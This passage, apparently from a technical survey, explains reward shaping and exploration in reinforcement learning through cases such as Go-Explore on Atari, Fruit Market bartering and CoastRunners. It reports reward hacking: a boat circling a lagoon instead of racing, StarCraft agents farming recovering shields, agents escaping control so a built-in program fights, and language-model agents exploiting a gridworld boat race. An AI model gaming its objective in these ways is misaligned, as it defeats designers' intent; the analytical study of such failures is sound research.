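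Designers sometimes add capture rewards because learning from wins alone has failed. *Solving Royal Game of Ur Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studied an ancient race game in which a captured piece has to start again. It first used a reward of 1 for winning, but the agent had trouble learning, so it changed the rewards to 100 for a win, 10 for each capture and 20 for landing on a particular safe square. The agent then learned faster. But without discounting, ten captures give as much reward as a win, and the capture and safe-square rewards aren't subtracted at the end, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy under the new rewards is the one most likely to win.

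### Playing Go for points

In Go, the player with more points wins, however small the margin. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a 9×9 board to predict and maximise the final score difference instead of the chance of winning. The agent received this reward only at the end of the game, so captures earned no immediate reward. The experiment therefore separates the effect of rewarding the margin instead of the win from the effect of giving rewards early.

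After playing 1.4 million games against itself, the agent lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, one of the paper's co-authors, despite reaching clearly better positions several times. It seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better final result. In balanced positions, it lost by trying to increase its lead when a narrow win was available.

Only the second habit, risking a win for more points, fits the written reward. Suppose a safe move wins by 1.5 points, while a risky one has an even chance of winning by 15.5 or losing by 8.5. The risky move has the higher expected score, 3.5 points, so an agent that maximises points should take it, even though it halves the chance of winning. Such an agent should also sacrifice stones whenever this improves the final score, so the trained agent's reluctance to sacrifice them was a failure under its own reward.

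Pasqualini and colleagues also matched the agent against SAI, a program that learned from wins and losses. The agent won 48% of its games against a version of SAI rated at about 3,000 Elo, but only 15.5% against one rated at about 3,500. They conclude that training on score converged too early and produced a weaker player. Since they trained only one agent this way, the result may be partly due to chance or to their particular settings.

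### Games with a better reward further away

In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) tested agents on games with deliberately deceptive rewards. They trained five agents on each game, each for five million frames, using A2C, a policy-gradient method that also learns value estimates. In most games the agents settled on a strategy within two million frames, and earlier trials of twenty million frames had not suggested that longer training would help. For comparison, the team ran six planning programs that could simulate future play but had only 40 milliseconds for each move.

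*DeceptiCoins* offers two paths to the exit. One has a few gold coins close to the start, the other has more coins further away, and a player who enters either path can't turn back. On the smallest of three levels, the agents learned to take the path with more coins. On the second, they mostly learned to take it, with an average score of 3.79, but learning took several times longer. On the largest, they took the nearer coins and scored 2.0, while the best planning program scored 4.0. The rule was the same on every level, and only the distance to the better reward grew, as it did for the goal beyond the pit in the 25-cell grid.

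In *Flower*, players earn more by waiting. A seed is worth nothing when it appears but grows into a flower worth up to 10 points. A new seed starts growing once the player has collected the flower and moved away. An untrained agent collects flowers slowly, which accidentally gives them time to grow. As the agents learned an efficient route around the garden during training, they reached the flowers earlier and their scores fell. They finished with an average of 229 points, compared with 605 for the best planning program.

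In *Invest*, the player first collects a few coins, then must spend points to earn more by giving them to any of three bankers, who return a larger sum later. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps, the red banker turns 7 into 15 after 60, and the blue banker turns 5 into 10 after 90. Giving points to a banker lowers the score immediately, much as sacrificing a queen does when the reward is based on captures.

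At first the agents ran into all three bankers by chance and scored fairly well. Their scores dropped as they learned to avoid the immediate loss, giving up the blue banker first, then the red and finally the green. Later they rediscovered the green banker and invested with it repeatedly. Their average score was 69.6 points, higher than five of the six planning programs but far below the best one's 190.

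The long delay makes it hard for the agent to connect the investment with the return. A2C updated its policy after every five steps, so it could credit a banker's later reward to the decision to invest only through its value estimates for the states in between. In all five runs, the agent learned to go to a far corner after investing and come back when the money arrived. The trip took about as long as the green banker needed to return the money. Bontrager and colleagues compare this behavior to superstition, because standing in the corner had no effect on the return.

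Refusing to invest can be the right choice under the agent's own objective. With the game's points as the reward and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, investing with the blue banker is worth −5 + 10 × 0.99⁹⁰, or about −0.95, compared with 0.70 for the green banker and 1.21 for the red. An agent with that discount factor should leave the blue banker alone, but it misses the best investment by neglecting the red one.

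Bontrager and colleagues also tested *WaferThinMints*, in which each of the first nine mints earns a point but eating a tenth ends the game and subtracts 20 points. The agents averaged −6.2 points, worse than every planning program. Their training had not converged, so it is unclear whether they would have learned when to stop with more training.

### Farmers who eat what they could trade

In all of these games the agent can discover the better strategy alone, but trading requires another agent to discover it too. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 16 agents from scratch in a simulated world called Fruit Market, with ten playing in each episode. Half the players are Apple Farmers and half are Banana Farmers. An Apple Farmer standing at a ripe apple tree always harvests two apples in one step, but at a banana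 tree it has only a 5% chance per step of harvesting two bananas. It gets a reward of 1 for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. The numbers are reversed for Banana Farmers.

If an Apple Farmer swaps one apple for one banana with a Banana Farmer, each turns a reward of 1 into a reward of 8. To trade, both have to keep their fruit, meet, and make matching offers. An agent that has only learned to eat will eat its apple at once and have nothing to offer. It can also earn reward without trading by waiting at a banana tree, which takes twenty steps on average but yields two bananas worth 16 in total.

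The standard version of Fruit Market also has a hunger penalty. A player who has not eaten for 30 steps loses 1 per step until it eats some fruit. Johanson and colleagues compared three versions:

| Version | Inefficient harvesting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger penalty | Allowed | Trade emerges quickly |
| No hunger penalty | Allowed | Virtually no trade |
| No hunger penalty | Impossible | Trade emerges, but more slowly |

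Without the penalty, the agents carried less than one fruit of each type on average, and Apple Farmers mostly harvested bananas. The agents' collective reward was much lower than with the penalty. Removing a penalty cannot reduce the reward from any given behaviour, so the trading strategies from the standard version would still have earned at least as much. The agents did not find those strategies, which makes this an exploration failure.

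The third version helps explain why. When an Apple Farmer could harvest only apples, it at first ate them almost immediately, but it always had apples it could offer in trade. After about 30 million steps, agents began to carry extra fruit and trade grew quickly. Johanson and colleagues conclude that agents had not traded before because they ate everything at once and harvested only what they themselves liked to eat.

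The hunger penalty worked against both. It gave agents a reason to keep spare fruit, and Apple Farmers a reason to pick apples, which they could harvest reliably. Once they held some, random offers occasionally led to a trade. A hungry agent never gets the lost reward back, so the penalty isn't potential-based and the theorem doesn't cover it. However, trained agents avoided the penalty almost entirely, so it reduced their reward only slightly.

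A single agent could not have escaped by changing its own behaviour, because carrying fruit brings no benefit if nobody else makes offers, so eating it is sensible. The whole population lacked the better strategy. When Johanson and colleagues raised the penalty for each step from 0.25 to 1, trade between agents largely disappeared. With the same penalty, agents did learn to trade with a fixed marketplace that made the same offer throughout training. This suggests that needing a partner to learn at the same time was a major obstacle.

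Some agents gave up their favourite food to earn more later. On a map with walls, apples were plentiful on one side and bananas on the other, and prices differed between the two. Agents in the middle region could trade with both sides. When that region had a quarter of its usual trees, about half of the agents there became merchants, who bought fruit where it was cheap and sold it where it was expensive. No merchants appeared when it had half the usual trees or more. A merchant Apple Farmer gave up bananas worth 8 each for apples to resell. Merchant Apple Farmers earned 22% more than the others in their region, and merchant Banana Farmers earned 32% more.

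No merchants appeared on a map without walls either, even where scarce trees in the middle produced large price differences. This may not have been a failure, because every group of agents on the open map earned more on average than the merchants did on the most similar walled map. Johanson and colleagues therefore could not conclude that the agents were missing a better strategy.

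## Atari games: standing still in Pitfall! and getting lost in Montezuma's Revenge

The Arcade Learning Environment is a program that runs dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. Researchers have used it as a standard test for reinforcement learners since 2013. The agent sees the screen, chooses joystick moves and usually receives changes in the score as its reward. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to beat an average human player on all 57 games in the usual set. It passed 51 of them within 5 billion frames of play but needed 78 billion, or about 41 years at the console's normal speed, to pass the last one, Skiing.

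Pitfall!, Montezuma's Revenge and Skiing were among the last six games. In Pitfall!, the agent loses points by moving around before it gains any. In Montezuma's Revenge, almost none of the agent's early actions affect its score. In Skiing, the agent gets no feedback on its mistakes until the finish line.

### Pitfall!: why agents learn not to move

The player in Pitfall! searches 255 rooms for treasure. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) note that the rooms contain only 32 positive rewards, while many actions bring small penalties. An untrained agent runs into the penalties long before it finds a treasure. Ordinary agents therefore learn to stand still or step back and forth near the start, and score zero or less.

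The highest possible score is 112,000, an average of 3,500 per treasure, so standing still is far from the best strategy. It resembles the early exit in the corridor. An agent that moves a little more often loses points at once and reaches a treasure too rarely to make up for the loss. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this to a robot that searches for disaster survivors and loses reward for damaging itself. At first, the robot damages itself much more often than it finds anyone, so it learns not to explore.

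Reward clipping, a common training practice, makes the problem worse. Scores vary widely between games, so many designers keep only the sign of each reward and train the agent on 1, 0 or −1, as Machado and colleagues describe. A treasure worth 3,500 points then counts for 1, and the smallest penalty counts for −1. If an agent incurs two penalties for each treasure it collects, it gains thousands of points in the game but loses 1 per treasure in training. An agent skilled enough to avoid the penalties could still earn a total reward of up to 32, so this remains an exploration failure. But with clipped rewards, the agent has to become much more skilful before moving earns more reward than standing still.

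### Montezuma's Revenge: a long way to the first reward

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a series of chambers to collect keys and other items while avoiding enemies and traps. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) reports that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. Before the first reward, the agent is on a plateau, because its experience gives it no reason to prefer any action.

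In a standard training run of 200 million frames, an agent that chose a random action every four frames would find a reward about a hundred times. It could learn from these, but later rewards also require precise sequences of actions, often hundreds long. Ecoffet and colleagues report that agents without any special exploration method scored at most 2,500 and never finished the first level, even with up to 22 billion frames of experience. UCT, a well-known search method that plans ahead inside the game, scored zero because there were too many possible states to search.

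### Skiing: a penalty that arrives at the finish

In Skiing, the player steers downhill through a series of gates. The Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Skiing*, gives the reward entirely in seconds, with five seconds added for each missed gate. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) says that the agent receives a small penalty at each step for the time that has passed, but receives the gate penalties only when the skier finishes. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues instead describe the whole reward as arriving at the end. On either account, the agent may not receive the penalty for a missed gate until hundreds of steps later.

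Discounting normally encourages an agent to collect points early. With penalties, it encourages the agent to put them off. Suppose each step costs c, the gate penalties add up to P, and the skier takes T more steps to finish. The discounted return is approximately

$$G = -\frac{c}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^{T}\left(\frac{c}{1-\gamma} - P\right)$$

If P is larger than c/(1 − γ), the term in brackets is negative, and the agent improves its return by taking longer.

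The best possible score is −3,272, for a run of 32.72 seconds, which takes about 500 steps. Each step therefore takes about 6.5 points off the score, and each missed gate takes off 500. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is 650 points, so an agent that has missed two gates does better by delaying the finish. With γ = 0.999, it would have to miss 14 gates, and with γ = 0.9998, it would have to miss 66, which is more than the course has.

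At γ = 0.99, a perfect run is still the best strategy, but an agent gains almost nothing by learning to ski well. The perfect run has a discounted return of about −646, while dawdling for 4,500 steps has a return of about −650. At γ = 0.9998, the perfect run is ahead by more than 16,000.

Reward clipping causes a different failure by misspecifying the reward. If no reward can be lower than −1, the agent loses 1 point per step and at most 1 more for all the missed gates together. The best policy is then to race straight down and ignore the gates. Rainbow, an improved version of the Deep Q-Network that clips its rewards, scored −12,958. A 30-second run that missed twenty gates would score about −13,000, so Rainbow may have learned this policy.

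*Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* trained an agent with unclipped rewards, a discount factor of about 0.9998 and an update designed to stabilize learning. It scored −3,697, better than the average human's −4,337. An ordinary Deep Q-Network with the same settings scored −29,751, worse than random play at −17,098 and about the penalty for 4,500 steps of delay. The high discount factor made the ordinary agent give weight to distant rewards, but that was not enough by itself to produce a good score.

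### Rewarding the agent for finding something new

Designers can encourage an agent to explore by adding an *exploration bonus*, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The simplest kind is based on how many times the agent has visited a state. On the nth visit, the agent might receive a bonus of 1/√n, which is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. This works poorly with raw Atari screens because two screens are rarely identical, so nearly every one would count as new.

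*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to measure novelty without counting, using two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a set of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers from the same screen. The agent's bonus is the second network's prediction error, which falls for the kinds of screen the agent sees often and stays high for unfamiliar ones.

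With this bonus, their agent beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge and occasionally finished the first level. By 2019, the best agents with exploration bonuses averaged about 11,500 points. But agents with bonuses still scored no more than zero on Pitfall! when they had no human demonstrations and the test included some randomness.

### How a bonus can distract the agent

An exploration bonus changes the reward, so it can give the agent a new reason to ignore the goal. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues demonstrated this in a room of 15 by 15 cells. Stepping on a coin earns the agent 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 200 steps. If the bonus for visiting new cells is large enough, the agent earns more by avoiding the coin and exploring the rest of the room. For example, with a bonus of 0.01 per cell, 199 new cells would add up to almost 2.

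The same thing happened in the Atari game Surround. Trapping the opponent scores a point but sends the player back to the starting position, while continuing to wander brings up new screens. An earlier agent called Never Give Up, which had a strong exploration bonus, played no better than chance.

Never Give Up was supposed to learn several policies at once, including one that ignored the bonus. It used a single network to estimate the values of all of them, and the large bonuses made the values of the game's own rewards hard to learn. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues gave the two kinds of reward separate networks and added the estimates together afterwards:

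$$Q(s,a) = Q_{\text{game}}(s,a) + \beta\,Q_{\text{bonus}}(s,a)$$

Here β is the weight on the bonus. The new agent could learn the value of winning points even while another of its policies was exploring, and its score on Surround became nearly perfect.

Unpredictable screens can also cause problems if the bonus depends on how badly the agent predicts the next image. In a maze with a television that shows random static, the agent can collect bonuses forever by watching the television, because the static never becomes predictable. Random network distillation reduces this problem because its second network sees the current screen and does not have to guess the next one. But a constant supply of unfamiliar images can still produce errors.

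Danger can have a similar effect. If an agent usually dies soon after entering a risky situation, it gets little experience of that situation and keeps earning a bonus for it. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent could earn a larger bonus by jumping back and forth over a moving skull than by walking through a familiar room, even though the jumping brings it no closer to a key.

### How Agent57 learned to ski

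Agent57, which Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built from Never Give Up, combines two measures of novelty. The first compares each screen with earlier ones in the same episode, and resets when a new episode begins. The second uses random network distillation to measure novelty over all of training, and scales the first by a factor between 1 and 5.

The agent learns 32 policies, each with its own bonus weight β and a discount factor γ between 0.99 and 0.9999. Policies with large bonus weights get lower discount factors because bonuses arrive often, while policies trained mainly on the game's score get higher ones, which give more weight to distant rewards.

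Before each episode, a separate learning program chooses one of 32 policies based on the undiscounted game score each has earned over recent episodes. In several games, it first chose mostly exploratory policies with short horizons, then moved to longer horizons as the agent improved. In Skiing, it settled on a high discount factor as soon as the agent began to learn.

Agent57 eventually averaged −4,203 in Skiing, just above the human score. Looking so far ahead made its returns vary widely between episodes, which helps explain why it needed 78 billion frames. An earlier agent, R2D2, also beat the human score in Skiing with its discount factor fixed at 0.9999 and no exploration bonus, so looking far enough ahead seems to have mattered more in this game than seeking novelty. However, the same fixed discount factor made R2D2 unstable across the full set of games, so Agent57's ability to choose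 its discount factor was still useful.

*Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) solved Skiing in fewer than 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for the best run of Agent57, by connecting each mistake with its later penalty. Its agent learns to predict the reward at each moment as a sum of contributions from earlier states. When it reaches a state, it immediately receives that state's estimated contribution. If missing gates predicts a penalty at the finish, the agent receives the estimated penalty as it misses them. The agent trained only on these estimates instead of the game's own rewards.

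### Losing the way back

Ecoffet and colleagues suggested two reasons why agents given bonuses for reaching new states still struggled in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!. They called the first *detachment*. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes and explores half of the western one. By chance it then enters the eastern maze, finds many new states and explores all of it. The bonus on the path back through the western maze has already run out, and the neural network may have forgotten how to follow that path, so nothing leads the agent to the unexplored half, where large bonuses remain.

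They called the second *derailment*. To explore beyond a distant room, the agent first has to get there, but most algorithms add random actions throughout the journey. Suppose the journey needs 200 exact actions and exploration has a 2% chance of spoiling each one. The agent then arrives in about 1.8% of its attempts (0.98²⁰⁰). Reducing the randomness would help it arrive, but it would then explore less once it was there.

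### Go-Explore, step by step

Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore to avoid both problems. The program keeps an *archive* of places it has visited and the actions that led to each one. Storing every screen would take too much memory, so the program groups similar screens into *cells*. In the 2019 version, it shrank each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels with a few levels of brightness. Screens that produced the same image belonged to the same cell.

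The archive begins with the starting position, and the program repeats four steps:

1. It picks a cell from the archive, with a preference for those it has seen less often.
2. It returns to that cell without exploring on the way, by loading a saved state of the game.
3. It explores from there with 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that it moves in a consistent direction.
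4. It adds any new cells to the archive. If it has found a shorter or higher-scoring route to a known cell, it replaces the old route.

In Ecoffet and colleagues' 2021 experiments without a return policy, Go-Explore gave most cells a selection weight of 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times the program had seen the cell while exploring. The counting bonus has almost the same formula, but Go-Explore uses the formula to choose where to start, so the program does not have to rely on a shrinking bonus to learn the way back. The program also can't learn to stand still from the penalties in Pitfall! at this stage, because it keeps new cells even if it lost points reaching them. *Novelty search*, which selects for new behaviour and ignores the reward, is unaffected by such penalties for a similar reason.

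Ecoffet and colleagues compared Go-Explore with PPO on the simulated robot arm from the first section, giving PPO a counting bonus based on the same cells that Go-Explore used. After 2 billion frames, PPO had earned no reward for putting the object on the shelf. It received bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. Go-Explore found successful sequences within 20 million frames. Both methods defined a new state the same way, so the difference came from how they used that definition.

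### Turning a lucky sequence into a policy

At this point Go-Explore has a list of actions but no policy that can react to changes. The list works in the original Atari games because the same actions always produce the same result. To remove this predictability, Machado and colleagues introduced *sticky actions*, which make the game repeat the agent's previous action 25% of the time instead of carrying out the new one. In Space Invaders, this cut the score of the Brute, a program that essentially memorises good action sequences, from 1,432 to 148, while a Deep Q-Network's score barely changed.

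Go-Explore therefore has a second phase, called *robustification*, in which it trains a neural network with sticky actions. Ecoffet and colleagues used a method from *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*. The agent starts near the end of a successful sequence, where it needs only a few good actions to earn the reward. Once it succeeds reliably, training moves the starting point earlier in the sequence. Varied starting states solved the same problem in the corridor, and researchers also start language models from partial solutions for this reason.

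The 2021 version of Go-Explore produced these average scores with sticky actions:

| Game | Best earlier method | Go-Explore without game knowledge | Go-Explore with game knowledge | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 43,791 | 1,731,645 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 6,954 | 102,571 | 6,463 |
| Skiing | −10,386 | −3,660 | not tested | −4,336 |

For the version with game knowledge, Ecoffet and colleagues defined cells by the player's room and position. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also included the level and the keys the player held. Small hand-written programs extracted this information from the screen. The final policy still received only the screen as input, so the extra knowledge helped with exploration but was not given to the trained agent.

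With this game knowledge, the program found all 255 rooms in Pitfall!, and the trained agents came close to the maximum score. Without it, Go-Explore learned not to stand still and also beat the average human, but its score was equivalent to only about two of the game's 32 treasures. In Montezuma's Revenge, the version with game knowledge beat the human record of 1.2 million points.

### Is loading a saved game fair?

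A robot in the real world can't load a saved state. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledged in their 2019 paper that their initial announcement of Go-Explore had started a debate about whether researchers should allow agents to do this. They argued that designers already train many agents in simulators before using them elsewhere, so it makes sense to use what a simulator can do. The robot-arm task supports this argument for training, but it doesn't show that Go-Explore could learn without a simulator.

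"First return, then explore" (2021) reports tests of a version of Go-Explore that had to play its way back to each cell, a group of similar game states. Its policy receives the current screen and the next cell to reach. It follows the best known route one cell at a time, with a reward of 1 for reaching the next cell or any of the nine after it, and a reward of 3 at the end of the route. The program also trains on its successful journeys, which are rare at first.

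This policy can become too certain of a bad action, as the corridor agent did. If it takes too long to reach the next cell, the program makes its choices more random. It divides the numbers from which the policy computes its probabilities by

$$e = 1 + (0.01\,k)^2$$

where k is the number of steps beyond the time limit. With two possible actions, a policy that originally chose one of them 99% of the time would choose it only about 71% of the time after 200 extra steps.

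Without saved states, Go-Explore averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall!, far above both the average human and the best earlier methods. Saved states are therefore not essential, but they do seem to help a great deal, since the version that used them scored about 18 times as much in Montezuma's Revenge and five times as much in Pitfall!. Scores without them were still rising when training ended, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

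Learning to return also helped the agent explore. Once it reached a cell, it could use its policy to aim for other cells, and it discovered about four times as many new cells this way as with random actions. A policy that has learned to cross one obstacle can use the same skill elsewhere, so the agent doesn't have to solve the problem again each time, as it would with random actions.

The version without saved states still used the hand-written cells, so the objection that Go-Explore relied on knowledge of the game still applies. Agent57 beat the average human in both games without saved states or hand-written cells. However, Ecoffet and colleagues note that its tests did not include sticky actions, so its scores are not directly comparable with Go-Explore's.

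### Written instructions and new rewards

More recent work has often given agents extra information about these games or changed their rewards. *Read and Reap the Rewards* (2023) used instruction manuals to help agents learn Atari games. According to the Skiing instructions, missed gates count against the player's time. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) gave a model that processes images and text a more detailed description of the game, including the facts that the skier can't move uphill, that gates above the skier no longer matter and that each missed gate adds five seconds to the player's time. An agent that learned only from its score would have to work all this out from the penalty at the finish.

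A language model can also write the reward itself. *OCALM* (2024) used a short description of Skiing to produce a program that rewards the agent for passing gates and penalises it for collisions and for being close to an obstacle. The penalty for being close could be deceptive, because the program's collision check treats the flags as obstacles and the skier has to pass between two flags to clear a gate. If this penalty includes the flags and is too large, the agent could learn to avoid the gates.

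Researchers have continued to replace the reward in Skiing to make the game easier to learn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) called the original reward "malformed and sparse" and based its training reward on the skier's direction and speed, with a bonus of 100,000 for a change in the score. These rewards are not potential-based, so the theorem by Ng and colleagues does not guarantee that they preserve the best policy. The final tests used the game's original reward to keep the results comparable, and under that reward a fast run that misses the gates still scores badly.

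For Montezuma's Revenge, *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) still used random network distillation for exploration, a method Burda and colleagues had introduced six years earlier. It compared training from scratch with further training of an existing agent, in some cases with an extra term that encourages the agent to imitate earlier behaviour. Forgetting is also part of detachment, since an agent that has forgotten the way to a distant room can't continue exploring from there.

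## CoastRunners: when circling earns more than finishing

In Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge, agents that explored better also scored better. But in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent scored well by circling instead of finishing the race, and exploring better would not have given it a reason to finish.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark.

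The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It turned in a large circle, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

### Why better exploration would not have helped

An agent stuck at a local optimum could earn more with a very different policy. But OpenAI reports that the CoastRunners agent scored higher by circling than it could have by completing the course in the normal way. This suggests that the reward was misspecified, as it was for the pit worth 20 in the 25-cell grid.

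An even better strategy may exist, such as circling for most of the episode and then finishing. OpenAI did not compute the best policy. It also did not report the learning algorithm, the number of training runs, the discount factor, the length of an episode or the score for a normal finish. Without these details, nobody can work out how large a reward for finishing would have changed the agent's behaviour. It is also unclear whether the agent ever finished a race during training.

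### The loop against the finish

Some invented numbers show what the answer depends on. Suppose a circling boat earns 1 every 10 steps for ever, and each reward is multiplied by γ for every step until it arrives. Circling is then worth

$$V_{\text{loop}} = \gamma^{10} + \gamma^{20} + \gamma^{30} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma^{10}}$$

At γ = 0.99, this is 9.46. Suppose the boat can instead reach the finish at step 200, collect a single reward F and end the episode. Finishing is worth γ²⁰⁰F, or about 0.134F, so F must be more than about 71 for finishing to be worth more than the loop.

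| Discount factor | Finish reward needed if the loop never ends | Finish reward needed if episodes stop after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 71 | 70 |
| 0.995 | 53 | 49 |
| 0.999 | 121 | 48 |
| 0.9999 | 1,020 | 50 |

Raising the discount factor, γ, helps at first, because the finish is far away and a low γ makes it almost worthless. The required reward is lowest, at about 53, when γ is close to 0.995. Above that, raising γ favors the loop. At γ = 0.999, the finish keeps 82% of its value, but the loop is worth about 99, more than ten times as much as at 0.99. As γ approaches 1, the value of an endless loop grows without limit, while the finish can never be worth more than F. A higher discount factor helped agents learn to ski, but here it could make finishing a worse choice.

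If episodes last a fixed 500 steps, the boat can collect at most 50 rewards by circling, so a finish reward F of only about 50 is enough for a patient agent to prefer going straight to the finish. But the boat can also circle for 300 steps and then finish at the last moment. Without discounting, this earns 30 + F, compared with 50 for circling throughout and F for going straight to the finish, so it is the best of the three whenever F is more than 20. However large F is, an agent that can tell how much time is left should still circle first, even though the designers wanted a fast race.

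The layout of the course matters too. If the targets in this example gave a reward only every 40 steps, the finish reward needed at γ = 0.999 in an endless episode would drop from 121 to about 30. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) think the agent in the real game would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been placed slightly differently or the course had lacked a lagoon.

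### Letting the enemy recover

A similar loop appeared in the strategy game StarCraft II. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of small battles in which a separate learning agent controls each unit on one side. By default, the agents share a reward for the damage they deal, plus 10 points for each enemy killed and 200 for winning. The benchmark then scales these rewards so that the maximum total is about 20.

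Some enemies have shields that absorb damage and recover when nobody attacks them. The agents also earned reward for damaging shields. In Dharna and colleagues' collection, Mikayel Samvelyan recalls that agents learned not to kill these enemies when they could. Instead, they repeatedly let the shields recover and then damaged them again.

*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) provides training curves for the same exploit. It trained three units that shoot from a distance against five that fight at close range. After brief training, the agents won almost every battle. Later, their average return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable.

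This is stronger evidence of a misspecified reward than the CoastRunners case, because the agents had already learned to win and then moved away from winning, which an exploration failure can't explain.

The agents could farm shields and still win by killing the last enemy afterwards. Without discounting, each recovered shield adds to the return, so the best plan may be to keep the battle going and win just before time runs out, like the boat that circles before finishing. If the agents wait too long, the benchmark counts the battle as a defeat, which may be one reason the win rate became unstable.

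The exploit does not always appear. With the default reward, two of the algorithms that Samvelyan and colleagues tested won 87% and 91% of battles in the same scenario. The agents in the 2021 experiments trained for up to three days, so they may have had more time to discover the exploit.

A return above 20 can be a warning sign. *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lighter version of the benchmark, notes that recovering health and shields can push the return past its intended maximum. This could also happen in an ordinary battle, so designers still need to check the win rate or watch the agents play.

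### Rewards that pay only once

The simplest remedy is to reward each target only once. Suppose the three targets in the lagoon each give a single reward of 1, at steps 10, 20 and 30. At γ = 0.999, the finish reward needed to make finishing better than staying in the lagoon then drops from 121 to about 3.6.

In StarCraft, designers can reward kills instead of damage, since a dead enemy does not recover. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) compared this reward with others in similar battles. Each kill gave the agents the reward for winning divided by the number of enemies, so killing all of them doubled the reward for a win. The agents could not collect rewards by repeatedly damaging an enemy's shields as they recovered, but they also got no reward for weakening an enemy they failed to kill.

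One-time rewards can leave the agent on a plateau. Once the boat has hit all the targets in the lagoon, no reward there guides it toward the finish. The agent's input also has to include which targets it has already hit, or the same action in what looks like the same situation will sometimes give a reward and sometimes not.

Designers must also decide what counts as the same reward. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that played Pokémon Red and received a reward for each new screen. The program compared a shrunken image of the screen with those it had stored, and gave the reward only if none was a close match. The agent left the starting room but stayed near some animated water, flowers and walking characters, which kept producing screens that counted as new. Requiring a larger difference between screens led the agent to explore the rest of the map.

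Designers could go further and reward only the final result. The StarCraft benchmark offers this option, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but the team behind the 2021 experiments considered it far too hard to learn from in most of the battles. Rewarding only the result can also leave loopholes. Jakob Foerster, another of the benchmark's creators, told Dharna and colleagues about early agents that trained without intermediate rewards. They learned to move their units out of the area where they could control them, so StarCraft's built-in program took over and fought for them. The researchers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary.

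### Rewards for net progress

Another remedy is to reward the boat for moving forward along the course and penalise it equally for moving back. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small test tasks, including a simplified boat race. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes the race's rewards. The agent moves around a square track with four arrow tiles. Every step subtracts 1 from its reward, and entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow adds 3. A separate score, which the agent can't see, rewards clockwise moves and penalises anticlockwise ones.

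The track has eight cells, so a lap earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4. The agent can also step onto an arrow tile and back off again, which earns 3 − 2 = 1 every two steps, or 4 in the time a lap takes. Both strategies alternate between a net reward of 2 and a loss of 1, so they are equally good under the visible reward at any discount factor. Stepping back and forth is simpler to learn, but the forward and backward moves cancel out in the hidden score.

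*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* used the hidden score to train ten agents that went around the track properly. An agent trained on the visible reward found the exploit by itself.

Rewarding net progress fits the theorem by Ng and colleagues if the potential is the distance travelled along the course. On a circular track, the potential must also count laps, or the rewards over a full lap would cancel out. DeepMind (2020) uses CoastRunners as an example of intermediate rewards that changed the best policy because they were not potential-based.

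However, adding a potential-based progress reward to the CoastRunners score would not fix the problem, because it would leave the best policy unchanged, and under the original score that policy could still be to circle. The designers would have to replace the points for targets or make finishing worth more. To reward progress, they would also need a way to measure the boat's position. A reward based only on progress would not discourage crashes.

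### Telling or showing the agent what to do

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave several language models a text version of the boat race without training them on it. Although a language model could be told the goal directly, the instructions listed the possible moves without explaining the goal or the rewards. In one episode, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two cells, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

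GPT-5-mini also earned less visible reward than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, averaging 9.4 over 50-step episodes compared with 24.1, so although its behaviour looked like that of the CoastRunners boat, it was not maximising its reward. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its average hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. That was less than half of the 48.4 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without being told the goal.

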